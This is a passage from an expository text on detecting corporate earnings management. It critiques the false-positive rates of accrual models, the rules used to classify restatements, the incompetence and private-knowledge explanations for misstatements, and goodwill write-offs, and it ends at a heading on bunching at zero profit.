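Low power could be a matter of patience, since a researcher can collect more companies. A harder problem is that the residual contains more than manipulation:

residual = manipulation + honest errors in estimates + normal accruals the model failed to predict

A simplified business modeled by Kothari and colleagues shows where the last term comes from. The company sells a fixed fraction of its goods on credit, collects the money the next year and pays all its costs in cash, so its accruals equal that fraction times the change in sales. If every company in an industry sold 40 percent on credit, the Jones model would predict everyone's accruals perfectly. But suppose one company sells 60 percent on credit and its sales rise by 100. Its accruals are 60, the model predicts 40, and the remaining 20 counts as discretionary even though nobody has manipulated anything.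 If its sales rise by 200, the false signal doubles to 40.

Timing can have the same effect. Suppose the workshop wins a contract in November to furnish a hotel in March. It spends December building chairs, so its inventory grows before it has the extra revenue that the model would use to explain the growth. And even with a perfect model of normal business activity, the residual would still include the effect of an honest manager's optimism about bad debts.

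The residual also misses some earnings management. A manager who postpones servicing the saws saves cash and raises profit by the same amount, so accruals stay the same. This counts as earnings management if the manager did it to reach a profit target, but no accrual model will detect it.

Researchers usually compare a group of companies that has a motive to inflate profit with a group that lacks one. The comparison measures:

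difference in average residuals = difference in manipulation + difference in everything else

Adding more companies to the sample makes the left-hand side more precise but doesn't separate the two terms on the right. The omitted influences don't bias the comparison if they are the same in both groups. But companies with a motive to manipulate earnings are often unusual in other ways. For example, they may be growing quickly or have just had a terrible year.

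### False positives in unusual companies

The textbook chapter *Earnings management* evaluates measures by how well they detect earnings management when it is present and how they behave when it is absent. Researchers study the second by drawing many random samples of companies and testing each sample for manipulation. Because the companies weren't selected for having a motive to manipulate earnings, a test at the 5 percent level should come out positive in about 5 percent of samples.

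Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that the models met this standard for samples drawn from all companies. *Detecting earnings management using cross-sectional abnormal accruals models* reached the same conclusion for versions of the Jones models estimated across companies and a third version called the margin model. But Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney also found that every model produced too many false positives in samples of companies with extreme financial performance.

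Kothari and colleagues showed that performance didn't have to be very extreme for the models to go wrong. They ranked 122,798 company-years on various characteristics and drew samples of 100 from the top or bottom quarter. For companies with the lowest earnings relative to their share price, the Jones and modified Jones models wrongly indicated that managers had held profit down in 84.8 to 88.4 percent of samples. For those with low operating cash flow, the rate was 61.6 to 68.0 percent. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may reflect real earnings management, because companies in unusual circumstances may also have reasons to manage earnings. This is unlikely to explain most of them.

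One remedy is to add the previous year's return on assets (profit divided by assets) to the regression. The false-positive rate for companies with low earnings relative to price was still 59.2 percent, perhaps because accruals do not rise in a straight line with performance. Kothari and colleagues preferred performance matching. They paired each company with the one in the same industry and year that had the closest return on assets, then subtracted the second company's residual from the first's. This generally brought error rates much closer to 5 percent, though some bias remained.

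Matching adds a second company's random variation to every measurement. If the two residuals are unrelated, their difference has twice the variance of either, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large. In the researchers' data, the standard deviation rose from about 10 percent of assets to between 14 and 16 percent. The furniture example would need about 162 matched companies instead of 81 to give the same expected t-statistic.

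A matched company may also have manipulated its profit, in which case subtracting its discretionary accruals removes some of the manipulation the researcher wants to find. Kothari and colleagues reply that most studies ask whether an event such as a sale of new shares leads to more earnings management than at similar companies without the event. That is a fair defense of those studies, but it means that discretionary accruals measure how far a company's reporting departs from that of a similar company, which may not be honest, rather than how far it departs from honest reporting.

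### The growth problem

Performance matching does little to control for growth. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017), in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices*, examined 203,090 sets of quarterly figures from 1991 to 2007. The Jones models already include a change in revenue, but researchers who use quarterly data usually measure it from one quarter to the next. For a toy shop, that change mostly reflects Christmas sales. It also ignores inventory built for future sales. The relationship between growth and accruals is also curved. Fast-growing companies often win customers by offering easier credit, so their receivables grow faster than their sales, while shrinking companies are slow to cut their costs.

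Collins and colleagues drew 250 samples of 200 companies each from the slowest-growing fifth and another 250 from the fastest-growing fifth. In the table below, a reliable test would give about 5 percent in both columns. Market-to-book, a rough indicator of expected growth, is a company's market value divided by the value of its equity in the accounts.

| Model | Slow growers wrongly found to understate profit | Fast growers wrongly found to overstate profit |
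|---|---|---|
| Jones | 52.8% | 32.0% |
| Modified Jones | 94.4% | 86.0% |
| Modified Jones, matched on return on assets | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Modified Jones with straight-line controls for return on assets, sales growth and market-to-book | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Modified Jones with separate baselines by fifths of the same three variables | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The modified model does worse than the original here because subtracting receivables also removes some genuine growth that the model should account for. This correction, meant to catch false credit sales, therefore makes honest fast-growing companies look more suspicious.

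These error rates follow from a simple formula. Suppose a model gives honest companies of some type an average residual of μ when it should give zero. For a test of overstated profit at the 5 percent level, the false-positive rate is:

1 − N(1.645 − μ√n ÷ σ)

Here n is the number of companies, σ is the standard deviation of their residuals, and N is the share of a standard normal distribution below the number in brackets. If μ is zero, the formula gives 5 percent. For the modified Jones model among fast-growing companies, μ was 0.89 percent of assets and σ was 4.72 percent. With 200 companies, the formula gives about 85 percent, close to the 86.0 percent the researchers observed.

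With only 50 companies, the false positive rate is about 38 percent, and with 800 a false positive is almost certain. A larger sample, the standard remedy for low power, therefore makes this problem worse. It makes the estimate of the average residual more precise, whatever caused that residual, so a small bias that random variation would have hidden becomes a highly significant finding of manipulation.

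The approach in the last row of the table divides companies into fifths by return on assets, by sales growth and by market-to-book. It then gives each fifth its own adjustment to the baseline, so the relationships need not be straight lines. It also avoids the increase in variance that comes from subtracting a matched company's figure. But among the largest companies, the test still wrongly found understated profit in 23.2 percent of samples.

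The problem affects published results because many of the events researchers examine for manipulation are more common among growing companies. Of the share-financed acquisitions that Collins and colleagues examined, 57 percent were by companies in the fastest-growing fifth. A manager who plans to pay with shares wants a high share price and so has a plausible motive to inflate profit, but the company's honest accruals are probably high too.

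Collins and colleagues repeated the tests for three such events with the modified Jones model, first as it stood and then with the controls by fifths. They measured performance by return on assets a year earlier. The figures are average discretionary accruals as a percentage of assets in the quarter before the event:

| Event | Modified Jones | With controls for performance and growth |
|---|---|---|
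| Stock splits | 0.531% | −0.008% |
| Sales of new shares | 0.578% | 0.215% |
| Acquisitions paid for with shares | 0.665% | 0.052% |

Only the result for sales of new shares remained statistically significant, and it shrank by more than half. The authors estimate that nearly three quarters of the 32 published quarterly studies they reviewed could have a serious bias of this kind. Their evidence comes from quarterly data, so it does not show that annual studies are equally affected.

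Controls for growth can also remove real manipulation from the measure. Suppose a company's sales really grew by 5 percent, but its manager invents enough sales to report 30 percent. The controls compare it with companies that really grew by 30 percent, whose receivables are high, so some of the invented receivables will look normal. Collins and colleagues tested the expanded models on companies that had restated their accounts and report that the models could still identify earnings management among them. The sample contains only misstatements that somebody discovered, but the result suggests that the controls don't remove all real manipulation.

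### The check against known frauds

Simulations depend on the researcher's idea of what manipulation looks like. Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007) instead tested the measures on companies that the SEC had charged with fraud. (This is Keith Jones; the Jones model is named after a different Jones.) Their sample had 118 companies and 188 fraudulent company-years, and included Enron, Tyco and Xerox. Where they could find the size of the fraud, the median overstatement of profit was 4.4 percent of opening assets and the mean was 14 percent. These amounts are large compared with the 1 to 5 percent in the earlier power tests, so the frauds should have been fairly easy for the models to detect.

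Every company in the sample had overstated its profit, yet discretionary accruals were negative in about 27 percent of the fraudulent years under the Jones model and 39 percent under a performance-matched version. A measure with no information would be negative about half the time. The companies with negative figures included Enron and the hospital company HealthSouth.

A company can inflate its profit and still have a negative residual if its honest accruals are far below the baseline. Suppose the furniture company's true accruals were 70 below the model's prediction because customers had paid early and it had sold off old inventory. If its manager then invented 44 of credit sales, the residual would still be roughly −26, and the company would look conservative. Something similar may have happened in the real cases. When Jones and colleagues recalculated the measures from the companies'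 corrected figures, several of the Jones-type residuals were negatively associated with fraud, which suggests that the models' baselines were too high for these companies.

Fraudulent companies had higher average discretionary accruals than other companies on every measure. To test whether these measures add anything to simpler figures, Jones and colleagues ran regressions that predicted fraud while controlling for a company's size, operating cash flow, return on assets, debt and type of auditor. Total accruals were clearly associated with fraud, but residuals from the Jones, modified Jones and performance-matched models were not. Subtracting expected accruals to isolate manipulation seemed to make the figure less useful. Raw accruals also outperformed residuals in the F-score study by Dechow and colleagues.

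The choice of controls weakens this comparison. The paper defines total accruals as profit minus operating cash flow, and the regression controls for both profit and operating cash flow, each divided by opening assets. Two companies that match on both therefore have the same total accruals, apart from the effect of capping extreme values. Their Jones residuals can differ only because the model predicts different normal accruals for them, for example because one reported faster growth. Companies that commit fraud often report fast growth, which raises their predicted accruals and lowers their residuals. The regression's design may therefore partly explain why the residuals performed poorly in it. The count of negative residuals does not depend on the controls, so it is stronger evidence against using the models to identify individual frauds.

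A different kind of model did better. Dechow and Dichev (2002) compared changes in working capital with cash flows in neighboring years:

change in working capital = b₀ + b₁ × cash flow last year + b₂ × cash flow this year + b₃ × cash flow next year + error

If the cafés really owe the workshop 100, most of that money should arrive next year, but if the manager invented the cafés, the money won't arrive and the error term will be large. Jones and colleagues found that this error was associated with fraud even after they controlled for total accruals. A score developed by Beneish, which combines accruals with warning signs such as rising receivables relative to sales, also added information, but not when the researchers put it in the same regression as the Dechow–Dichev error.

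The Dechow–Dichev approach needs next year's cash flow, so an investor cannot use it when the accounts first appear. It also measures how badly accruals match cash, whatever the reason, so a café that goes bankrupt unexpectedly leaves the same gap as a café that never existed. It was the only type of measure associated with restatements without fraud, although that test had just 25 company-years.

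The models were somewhat better at indicating the size of a fraud than its presence. Among companies known to have committed fraud, most of the measures rose with the amount of the overstatement. But if discretionary accruals measured manipulation accurately, they and overstated profit should rise one for one in the researchers' regression, and every estimate was well below that. In the half of the sample with the smaller frauds, where the median fraud was 1.43 percent of assets, only the Dechow–Dichev error and a later refinement of it provided any information beyond total accruals.

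### Comparing groups

The best defense of these models is that researchers rarely need to identify individual companies. They ask questions such as whether managers inflate profit before selling shares, which they can answer by averaging over thousands of companies even if each residual is mostly noise. Across 2,951 sales of new shares, discretionary accruals averaged 0.215 percent of assets after the controls for performance and growth, with a t-statistic of 3.04. The standard deviation of the residuals in the full data set was 3.88 percent, about 18 times the average effect. Residuals this noisy can't justify accusing any one of the companies, but the average is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

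Bias could still explain the result. Kothari and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of new share sales and found that performance matching reduced the estimated discretionary accruals. Collins and colleagues reduced them further by controlling for growth. Companies that sell shares may differ from other companies in further ways, and controls only help with differences that researchers have thought of and can measure. The result would be more convincing if the same companies' accruals later reversed, as inflated accruals must.

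Collins and colleagues quote Ray Ball, an accounting researcher who argued in 2013 that strong prior beliefs about earnings management had led the field to tolerate weak research designs and publish false positives. Researchers who already expect manipulation see a positive residual among companies with a motive to manipulate earnings as confirmation, so they feel little pressure to ask what an honest company in that position would have reported.

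For a sound comparison, researchers therefore have to specify the motive before looking at the residuals and use a comparison group with similar performance and growth. They should also check how often their test gives a positive result for companies with those characteristics but without the motive. This check takes little extra work, because it needs only repeated random samples from the same database, and it would have exposed many of the errors that Collins and colleagues found.

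In recent work, Fiechter and Wallmeier try to derive the baseline from a theory of profit, instead of adding a control each time someone finds a new bias. They start with prior information about a company's true profitability and use Bayesian statistics to update it with the company's reported earnings and cash flow. The resulting estimate of true profitability implies an estimate of normal accruals, and discretionary accruals are the remainder. Several extensions of the Jones model can be linked to this framework, which may help researchers see what each extension assumes about honest companies. Researchers using the framework must still infer true profitability from figures that the manager helped prepare.

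## Separating deliberate misstatement from incompetence and from private knowledge

The workshop's bad-debt allowance of 2, against the auditor's best estimate of 5, could have several explanations. The manager may have known that 5 was about right and recorded 2 to keep the bank loan. A part-time bookkeeper may have reused last year's percentage without noticing that three of the cafés had closed. Or the manager may know that the café with the largest debt has just won a contract to run a hospital canteen and will have no trouble paying.

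An outsider sees the same 2 in each case. If the news about the canteen is true, the figure isn't even wrong, although it looks wrong to anyone who hasn't heard. Premise 2 says that honest reporting would not produce the pattern that looks like intent, so it has to hold against both incompetence and private knowledge. These explanations predict different things about what else an investigator should find:

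| | Meant to mislead | Could not do better | Knew more than outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Whichever way the manager needs | Both ways, unless the manager is an optimist | Whichever way the private facts point |
| Later results | Tend to contradict the figure | Tend to contradict the figure | Tend to support it |
| When the auditor objects | Resists corrections that hurt | Accepts most corrections | Offers evidence, unless it is confidential |
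| The rest of the accounts | May be immaculate | Late and full of small mistakes | May be immaculate |

Deliberate misstatement can occur alongside incompetence or private knowledge. A disorganized company is a convenient place to commit fraud, and a manager with real good news may still exaggerate it.

### What auditors look for

The PCAOB's fraud standard defines fraud by intent, but a footnote in it says that an audit is "not designed to determine intent". The footnote adds that intent is especially hard to determine for estimates, because an unreasonable estimate may be an honest mistake or an attempt to mislead.

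If an auditor thinks a misstatement might be intentional and its effect could be material, the PCAOB requires further work to determine whether fraud has occurred or is likely to have occurred. The auditor also has to consider what the misstatement implies about the manager's integrity, even if the amount is small. Managers supply much of the evidence in an audit, so an auditor who catches one lying about a small amount has less reason to believe what the same manager said about larger ones.

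When a manager corrects errors selectively, as the workshop's manager did, the auditor has to find out why, since there may be an innocent reason. Another of the PCAOB's signs of bias is a manager finding a new error that offsets one the auditor has just reported. Suppose the auditor reports that the allowance is 3 too low, and the next morning the manager finds that the provision for the guarantee on the chairs is 3 too high. Correcting both leaves profit unchanged. The second adjustment may be correct, but the auditor has to ask why nobody noticed the error earlier.

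The PCAOB also tells auditors to watch for estimates that swing from one end of their reasonable ranges to the other. If all the workshop's estimates raise profit in a poor year and lower it in a good one, that is better evidence of intent than a constant bias, because an optimist's estimates would raise profit in both years.

Auditors look for consistent bias by comparing last year's estimates with what happened afterward, a procedure called a retrospective review. If all eight of the workshop's estimates overstated profit, chance is a poor explanation, because eight independent errors that were equally likely to go either way would all overstate profit only one time in 256. But a recession could make all eight wrong in the same direction, and so could optimism. The PCAOB therefore treats consistent bias as a reason to look for a risk of fraud, for example by asking whether somebody ordered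 adjustments to reach a profit target.

The fraud standard also lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: a motive, an opportunity, and a way for the people involved to justify it to themselves. These conditions are of limited help in detecting fraud. Many honest managers also have bonuses that depend on profit and make estimates that nobody can easily corroborate, and the standard acknowledges that auditors may not be able to observe how people justify their actions to themselves.

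Regulators are not satisfied with how auditors handle fraud risk. The SEC warned in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors who start from the limits of their responsibility may become less skeptical and miss frauds. The PCAOB's project page *Consideration of Fraud in Financial Statement Audit* says that recent scandals continue to raise questions about how well auditors respond to fraud risk, and that staff are developing a proposal on whether and how to revise the fraud standard. CPA Practice Advisor reports that the AICPA has already added more specific requirements on skepticism and fraud risk to its own standard.

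### Sorting restatements into errors and irregularities

Researchers who study hundreds of restatements can't question the managers, so they need a rule they can apply to documents. Hennes, Leone and Miller proposed one in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (2008). According to *Accounting Restatements* (Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman, 2017), Hennes and her co-authors read the announcements that companies filed between 2002 and 2005. They classified a restatement as an irregularity if the company used the word "fraud" or "irregularity", or if the SEC, the Department of Justice or the company's own audit committee investigated. They classified everything else as an error. In their final sample of 630 firms, 24 percent of restatements were irregularities.

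Hennes and colleagues then checked the rule against lawsuits and share prices. Fraud-related class actions followed most of the irregularities, while the errors drew only one lawsuit in total. Share prices fell an average of 14 percent in response to an irregularity and 2 percent in response to an error.

These checks are reassuring, but they all rely on other people's reactions. Investors sell when a company announces a fraud investigation, and lawyers are more likely to sue when the share price has collapsed. The lawsuits and price falls may therefore partly reflect investors and lawyers reading the same announcements as the researchers and drawing the same conclusion. The rule can also misclassify both errors and intentional misstatements. An honest mistake may be large enough to prompt an investigation and so be counted as intentional, and an intentional misstatement that nobody investigates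 will count as an error if the company avoids the two words.

Even an imperfect rule can make a large difference to a study's results. With the proportions and price reactions above, the average reaction in a mixed sample would be:

0.24 × (−14) + 0.76 × (−2) = −4.9 percent

This is far from the typical reaction to either kind of restatement. Including errors also makes the effect of a motive look smaller. Suppose a loan condition doubles the rate of irregularities and has no effect on errors. If irregularities are 24 percent of restatements, total restatements rise by only 24 percent, and a researcher who expects a doubling may conclude that the loan condition hardly matters.

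Hennes and colleagues showed that separating irregularities from errors affects conclusions about how often chief executives and finance chiefs leave after restatements, and how this changes over time. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 percent of chief executives leave after an irregularity and 10 percent after an error. If the share of irregularities among restatements falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, overall departures fall from 22 percent to 13 percent. A researcher who didn't separate irregularities from errors could conclude that boards had become more forgiving, when only the mix of restatements had changed.

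The measured share of irregularities also depends on who classifies the restatements. Gillette and colleagues summarize a 2010 study by Plumlee and Yohn, who relied on companies' own explanations for 3,744 restatements from 2003 to 2006. Companies attributed 57 percent to internal errors, 37 percent to accounting rules that were unclear or required judgment, 3 percent to complex transactions, and only 3 percent to intentional manipulation. Hennes and colleagues' figure of 24 percent is higher partly because they excluded restatements that did not change net income. But a company explaining a wrong figure also has an obvious reason to call it an internal error.

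### Incompetence as a rival explanation

Gillette and colleagues argue that many companies choose weak accounting, and that this can be sensible. They call it "optimal incompetence". A small firm that barely breaks even may do better to correct an occasional mistake than to pay for the accountants who would have prevented it.

In their model, a company chooses the amount of accounting resources, A, that gives the largest net benefit:

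net benefit = b × S × ln(A) × ln(Π) − A × ln(S) − v × A × S

S is the company's size, Π is its expected long-run profitability, and b and v are positive constants. The first term is the benefit of good accounting, which rises more slowly as A grows. The other two terms are fixed and variable costs. At the best choice of A, one more unit adds as much benefit as cost:

b × S × ln(Π) ÷ A = ln(S) + v × S

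Solving for A gives:

A = b × S × ln(Π) ÷ (ln(S) + v × S)

Suppose b is 1, v is 0.1 and ln(Π) is 1, in arbitrary units. A company of size 10 then chooses accounting resources of about 3.0, and a company of size 100 chooses about 6.8. If the larger company's ln(Π) halves, so do the resources it chooses. The model assumes that good accounting is worth more to a profitable company, so it can't prove that claim. But it does show how honest managers who only want to maximize company value could end up with very different numbers of mistakes.

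This creates a problem for research on motives. The model predicts that unprofitable companies will restate more often because they spend less on accounting, but researchers who find this pattern may conclude that managers were hiding poor results.

To separate incompetence from deliberate misstatement, Gillette and colleagues looked for signs of weak accounting that have little to do with a wish to deceive. They measured how many days before the SEC's deadline a company filed its annual report and how many spelling errors the report contained, and combined these into one score for 38,185 annual reports. About 6.5 percent of the reports preceded a restatement in the following year. The rate was 8.5 percent for companies that filed late and 6.2 percent for those that filed on time. In a regression on the combined score, the rate was 7.3 percent for the lowest-scoring tenth of reports and 5.7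 percent for the highest-scoring tenth.

Spelling errors on their own had no statistically significant association with restatements, and in the regression their estimated effect had the wrong sign. The results therefore seem to depend mostly on filing dates, but a company can file late for reasons other than weak accounting. Gillette and colleagues acknowledge that companies with nothing to hide may file more promptly. An argument with the auditor over invented sales would also delay a report.

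The SEC's filing deadlines offer a partial answer, because companies don't set them. Until December 2003 every company had 90 days to file. The SEC then gave larger companies 75 days and, from December 2006, gave the largest only 60. A shorter deadline puts more strain on the accountants, whether or not the manager is honest. Using only the variation in the score that the deadlines predicted, the researchers estimated restatement rates of 8.3 percent for the lowest tenth of scores and 5.2 percent for the highest. When they compared companies whose deadlines changed with similar-sized companies whose deadlines did not, the estimates were 8.3 and 4.4 percent. Both results were significant only at the 10 percent level. A shorter deadline also leaves the auditor less time, and a hurried auditor may miss frauds as well as mistakes. The researchers controlled for unusually high or low audit fees,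 but this only partly addresses the problem.

They then tested whether adding the score weakened the apparent effect of seven incentive variables: profitability, share returns, new borrowing or share issues, debt, market-to-book, sales growth and size. It reduced the estimated effect of profitability by 13 percent and the effects of debt and sales growth by about 5 percent each, but the seven variables together remained highly significant. For restatements as a whole, incompetence explained only a small part of the apparent effect of incentives, although a better measure of accounting resources might explain more.

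The effect looked larger for irregularities. For this test, Gillette and colleagues classified the third of restatements with the worst share price reactions as irregularities and the rest as errors, instead of using the Hennes rule. Among the irregularities, the p-value for the seven incentive variables rose from 0.047 to 0.125 when they added the score. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if none exists, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. They concluded that incentives no longer added any explanatory power.

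That conclusion is too strong. The first p-value came from a statistic of 14.26, and a p-value of 0.125 corresponds to about 11.3 on the same scale. The evidence for incentives weakened by about a fifth, which happened to take it below the usual threshold for significance.

The results for the errors group are also a reason for doubt. Incentives to mislead should not predict pure errors, yet the same seven variables predicted the supposed errors very strongly. The statistic was 37.26, and it barely changed when the researchers added the score. The errors group was about twice as large, which explains some of the difference. But either the share price rule put many irregularities in the wrong group, or the seven variables measure more than incentives, and both are plausible. The median price fall in the irregularities group was 6.4 percent, much milder than the average fall of 14 percent that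 Hennes and colleagues found.

Gillette and colleagues applied the same argument to economic booms. Earlier researchers had suggested that fraud rises in good times because investors check less. Booms also bring new customers, products and acquisitions, which make more work for accountants. Moving from the lowest to the highest tenth of accounting resources reduced the restatement rate by 4.6 percentage points in periods of high sales growth and by 2.3 points in other periods. Overworked accountants could therefore explain some of the misreporting that earlier studies attributed to fraud.

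Weak accounting can also encourage fraud, since a manager is more likely to misreport when nobody is likely to notice. In the researchers' own equations, the effect of accounting resources has two parts:

total effect = effect through mistakes + effect through the temptation to misreport

Some misstatements attributed to weak accounting resources may therefore be fraud, even when an incentive seems to have no effect after controlling for those resources. The study also counts restatements without recording whether the original figures were too high or too low. The direction matters because incompetence can explain why a company makes many errors but doesn't readily explain why nearly all of them raise profit.

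### Private knowledge and the value of goodwill

When one company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts, it records the excess as an asset called goodwill. If the workshop pays 100 for an upholstery business with identifiable net assets worth 70, it records goodwill of 30. This goodwill represents the extra profit the workshop hopes to earn from the purchase, so its value depends partly on what the manager does next, and few figures are harder to audit. If the profit never appears, the manager can blame the economy, and that would be hard to disprove in court.

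In 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued SFAS 142, a new rule for goodwill. It required companies to test goodwill periodically and write it down if its estimated value had fallen below the recorded amount, instead of reducing it by a regular amount each year. The FASB expected managers to use these estimates to convey what they privately knew about future cash flows. Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, tested this expectation against the possibility that managers would use their discretion in their own interest.

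One study examined companies whose goodwill had probably lost value. Each company's market value started above its book value, which is the value of its equity in the accounts, but was below it at the end of the next two years. There were 124 such cases from 2003 to 2006, and in 69 percent of them the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

Managers who privately expected a recovery would have had a good reason not to write off goodwill. They would also have had a reason to buy shares while they were cheap, either personally or through the company. Ramanna and Watts therefore compared the 86 companies that took no write-off with the 38 that did:

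| | No write-off | Write-off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bought back shares, on balance | 24% | 24% | 0.93 |
| Insiders bought shares, on balance | 22% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Annual report used more "achievement" words than a similar company's | 57% | 54% | 0.78 |
| Annual report was very hard to read | 78% | 59% | 0.04 |
| Loan conditions likely to depend on goodwill | 78% | 63% | 0.09 |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus, which probably depended on goodwill | 57% | 39% | 0.07 |
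| Stock exchange had delisting rules that depended on goodwill | 51% | 53% | 0.88 |

None of the measures supported the private-knowledge explanation. The readability result went against it, since a manager with good news has little reason to write an obscure report. Among the 96 companies with standard data, neither the mean nor the median share return over the following year differed significantly between companies with a write-off (mean 17.2 percent, median 13.3 percent) and those without one (mean 22.9 percent, median 12.4 percent).

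Loan conditions and bonuses did differ in the direction that self-interest predicts. Both p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Ramanna and Watts treat anything below 0.10 as significant. If none of the three contract motives in the table mattered and the tests were independent, two or more tests would fall below 0.10 by chance about 3 percent of the time.

The sample is too small to rule out private knowledge. For share buybacks, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 16 percentage points in either direction. That is about as large as the differences in loan conditions and bonuses (15 and 18 points) that Ramanna and Watts treat as evidence of self-interest. Some companies with good private news may also have lacked the cash to buy back shares.

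Ramanna and Watts checked these measures in two ways. They worried that share buying might raise a company's share price enough to remove the company from the sample, but buying by companies or insiders was more common among companies that stayed in the sample (41 percent) than among those whose market values recovered (29 percent). They also tested buybacks on companies from 1996 to 2000, under the previous goodwill rule, and found that 36 percent of companies without a write-off bought back shares, compared with 22 percent of those with one. Buybacks therefore seem able to reveal private knowledge in at least some circumstances, which makes the absence of this pattern under the new rule more informative.

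The evidence for self-interest also has problems. The bonus measure records whether the chief executive received a cash bonus that year, but a write-off lowers profit, which can itself eliminate the bonus. An honest write-off could therefore produce the same association between write-offs and missing bonuses.

The loan measure records whether a company had loan conditions, but not how close it was to breaching them. The published percentages imply that 67 of the 91 companies with such conditions (74 percent) took no write-off, compared with 19 of the 33 companies without them (58 percent). Even if loan conditions caused this entire difference, they would account for only about 15 of the 86 cases without a write-off.

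Ramanna and Watts also ran eight regressions that controlled for other characteristics. Loan conditions predicted smaller write-offs in two of them, bonuses in four, and the chief executive's time in office in all eight. They suggest that long-serving chief executives are more likely to have made the acquisition themselves and would damage their reputations by writing it off. But whoever decided to pay 100 for the upholstery business is also likely to be the person who most sincerely believes it was worth 100, so the result for time in office could reflect either concern for reputation or honest optimism.

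A company could also follow the goodwill rule fully and write off nothing. The test had two steps. The company first compared the estimated value of each business unit with the unit's recorded net assets. If the estimated value was lower, the company subtracted the value of the unit's other net assets, and the remainder was the value of the goodwill. Suppose the upholstery unit is now worth 100, and the accounts record goodwill of 30 and other net assets of 90:

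| | Other net assets worth 70 | Other net assets worth 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole unit | 100 | 100 |
| Value left for goodwill | 30 | 15 |
| Required write-off of goodwill | 0 | 15 |

In the left column, the other assets have lost value but the goodwill hasn't. The company may not have to write down its machines either, because the rule for such assets required a write-down only if the total cash they would bring in was below their recorded value. The unit's market value is 20 below its recorded value, but nobody has broken a rule. A dishonest manager could reach the same result by claiming that machines worth 85 are worth 70.

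This example may help explain another of Ramanna and Watts's findings. Write-offs were smaller when a company's other net assets were harder to value from market prices. In one regression, when their measure of this difficulty was one standard deviation higher, the write-off was smaller by about 11 percent of recorded goodwill. Self-interested managers could produce this pattern by using the extra freedom that hard-to-value assets give them. But companies that follow the rules could also produce it, if assets of this kind lose value in ways the rules don't require them to record.

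Ramanna and Watts acknowledge that some companies may have avoided write-offs legitimately, and required two years of low market values to reduce such cases. For example, a company's goodwill might have belonged to a thriving unit while a different unit lowered the company's market value. This can't explain much among companies with only one business segment, yet 36 of those 52 companies, again 69 percent, took no write-off. In some of the regressions, though, companies whose shares had performed worse during the year took larger write-offs, as the rule intended. Two other predicted motives, the risk of delisting and the sensitivity of the share price to profit, had no detectable effect.

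The study therefore gives some evidence that self-interest affected write-offs and little evidence that private knowledge did. It can't show which of the 86 companies should have written off goodwill. Most of the companies were also small and in trouble, with median assets of $210 million, so healthier companies may have treated their goodwill differently.

### How much place and direction add

Goodwill is among the hardest items in the accounts to check, but an investigator would expect many honest companies to have doubtful goodwill figures too. Statisticians call the fraction in the earlier odds formula, P(clue if deliberate) ÷ P(clue if honest), the likelihood ratio.

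Suppose 90 percent of deliberate misstatements fall in hard-to-check accounts, and so do 70 percent of honest errors, because those accounts are also hard to estimate. Suppose too that 95 percent of deliberate misstatements are favorable, compared with 50 percent of honest errors. If one misstatement in ten is deliberate to begin with, the clues have these effects:

| Clue | If deliberate | If honest | Likelihood ratio | Chance of intent, starting from 10% |
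|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hard-to-check account | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| Favorable | 95% | 50% | 1.90 | 17.4% |
| Both, if independent | 85.5% | 35% | 2.44 | 21.3% |

Knowing that a misstatement is in a hard-to-check account barely changes the chance that it was deliberate, even though nine in ten deliberate misstatements are in those accounts. The direction of the misstatement is more useful, but the two clues together still leave a chance of about 79 percent that it was honest. The starting rate, meaning the share of misstatements assumed to be deliberate before considering either clue, matters more than either clue. Both clues together give a 44 percent chance of intent if the starting rate is the 24 percent that Hennes and colleagues found among restatements, but only 7 percent if it is the 3 percent that companies admitted to in Plumlee and Yohn's data.

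Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the two clues, a misstatement's location and its direction, are independent within each group. Among honest errors, those in hard-to-check accounts must be favorable as often as those in easy-to-check accounts, and the same must hold among deliberate misstatements. Independence across the whole sample isn't enough.

Auditing can make the two clues dependent among honest errors. In a survey by Nelson and colleagues, auditors were more likely to demand corrections when a manager's choice raised profit. If auditors treat honest errors the same way, they will remove many favorable errors from accounts they can check and leave the unfavorable ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 honest errors in published accounts are in hard-to-check accounts, and that 42 of those 70 are favorable, compared with only 8 of the other 30. Half of all honest errors are still favorable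 and 70 percent are still in hard-to-check accounts, but 42 percent now have both features, rather than the 35 percent expected if the features were independent. If the clues remain independent among deliberate misstatements, the combined ratio falls from 2.44 to about 2.04.

The mistake becomes much more serious when an investigator counts several errors by the same manager. Suppose ten of the workshop's estimates are wrong and all ten are favorable. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.9 together gives about 613, which would raise the chance of intent from 10 percent to almost 99 percent. But this treats the errors as ten independent pieces of evidence, when the manager's optimism may have caused all of them.

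Suppose instead that one honest manager in five is an optimist whose errors are favorable 95 percent of the time, while the other four err equally often in both directions. A dishonest manager's errors are also favorable 95 percent of the time. The chance of ten favorable errors in a row is then:

dishonest manager: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

honest manager: 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.121

After ten favorable estimates, the likelihood ratio is about 5 and the chance of intent is about 36 percent. More favorable estimates would barely raise either figure, because the first ten have already ruled out nearly all the honest managers who err both ways. The honest managers who remain are optimists, who produce favorable errors as often as dishonest managers do. A year in which the manager needed profit to be low would be much more informative. An optimist would still underestimate bad debts that year,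 while a manager who was manipulating profit would probably overestimate them.

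## Bunching at earnings targets and the later reversal of accruals

An honest optimist and a manipulator can both overstate profit year after year, but a manipulator often needs a particular amount. A manager who wants to avoid reporting a small loss needs enough extra profit to cover it and may have little use for much more. An optimist's errors would be just large enough only by chance. Researchers can therefore look for profits just past a target, even if they don't know which account the manager used. They can also look at later years, because profit moved into this year has to be missing from another.

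### The gap at zero profit

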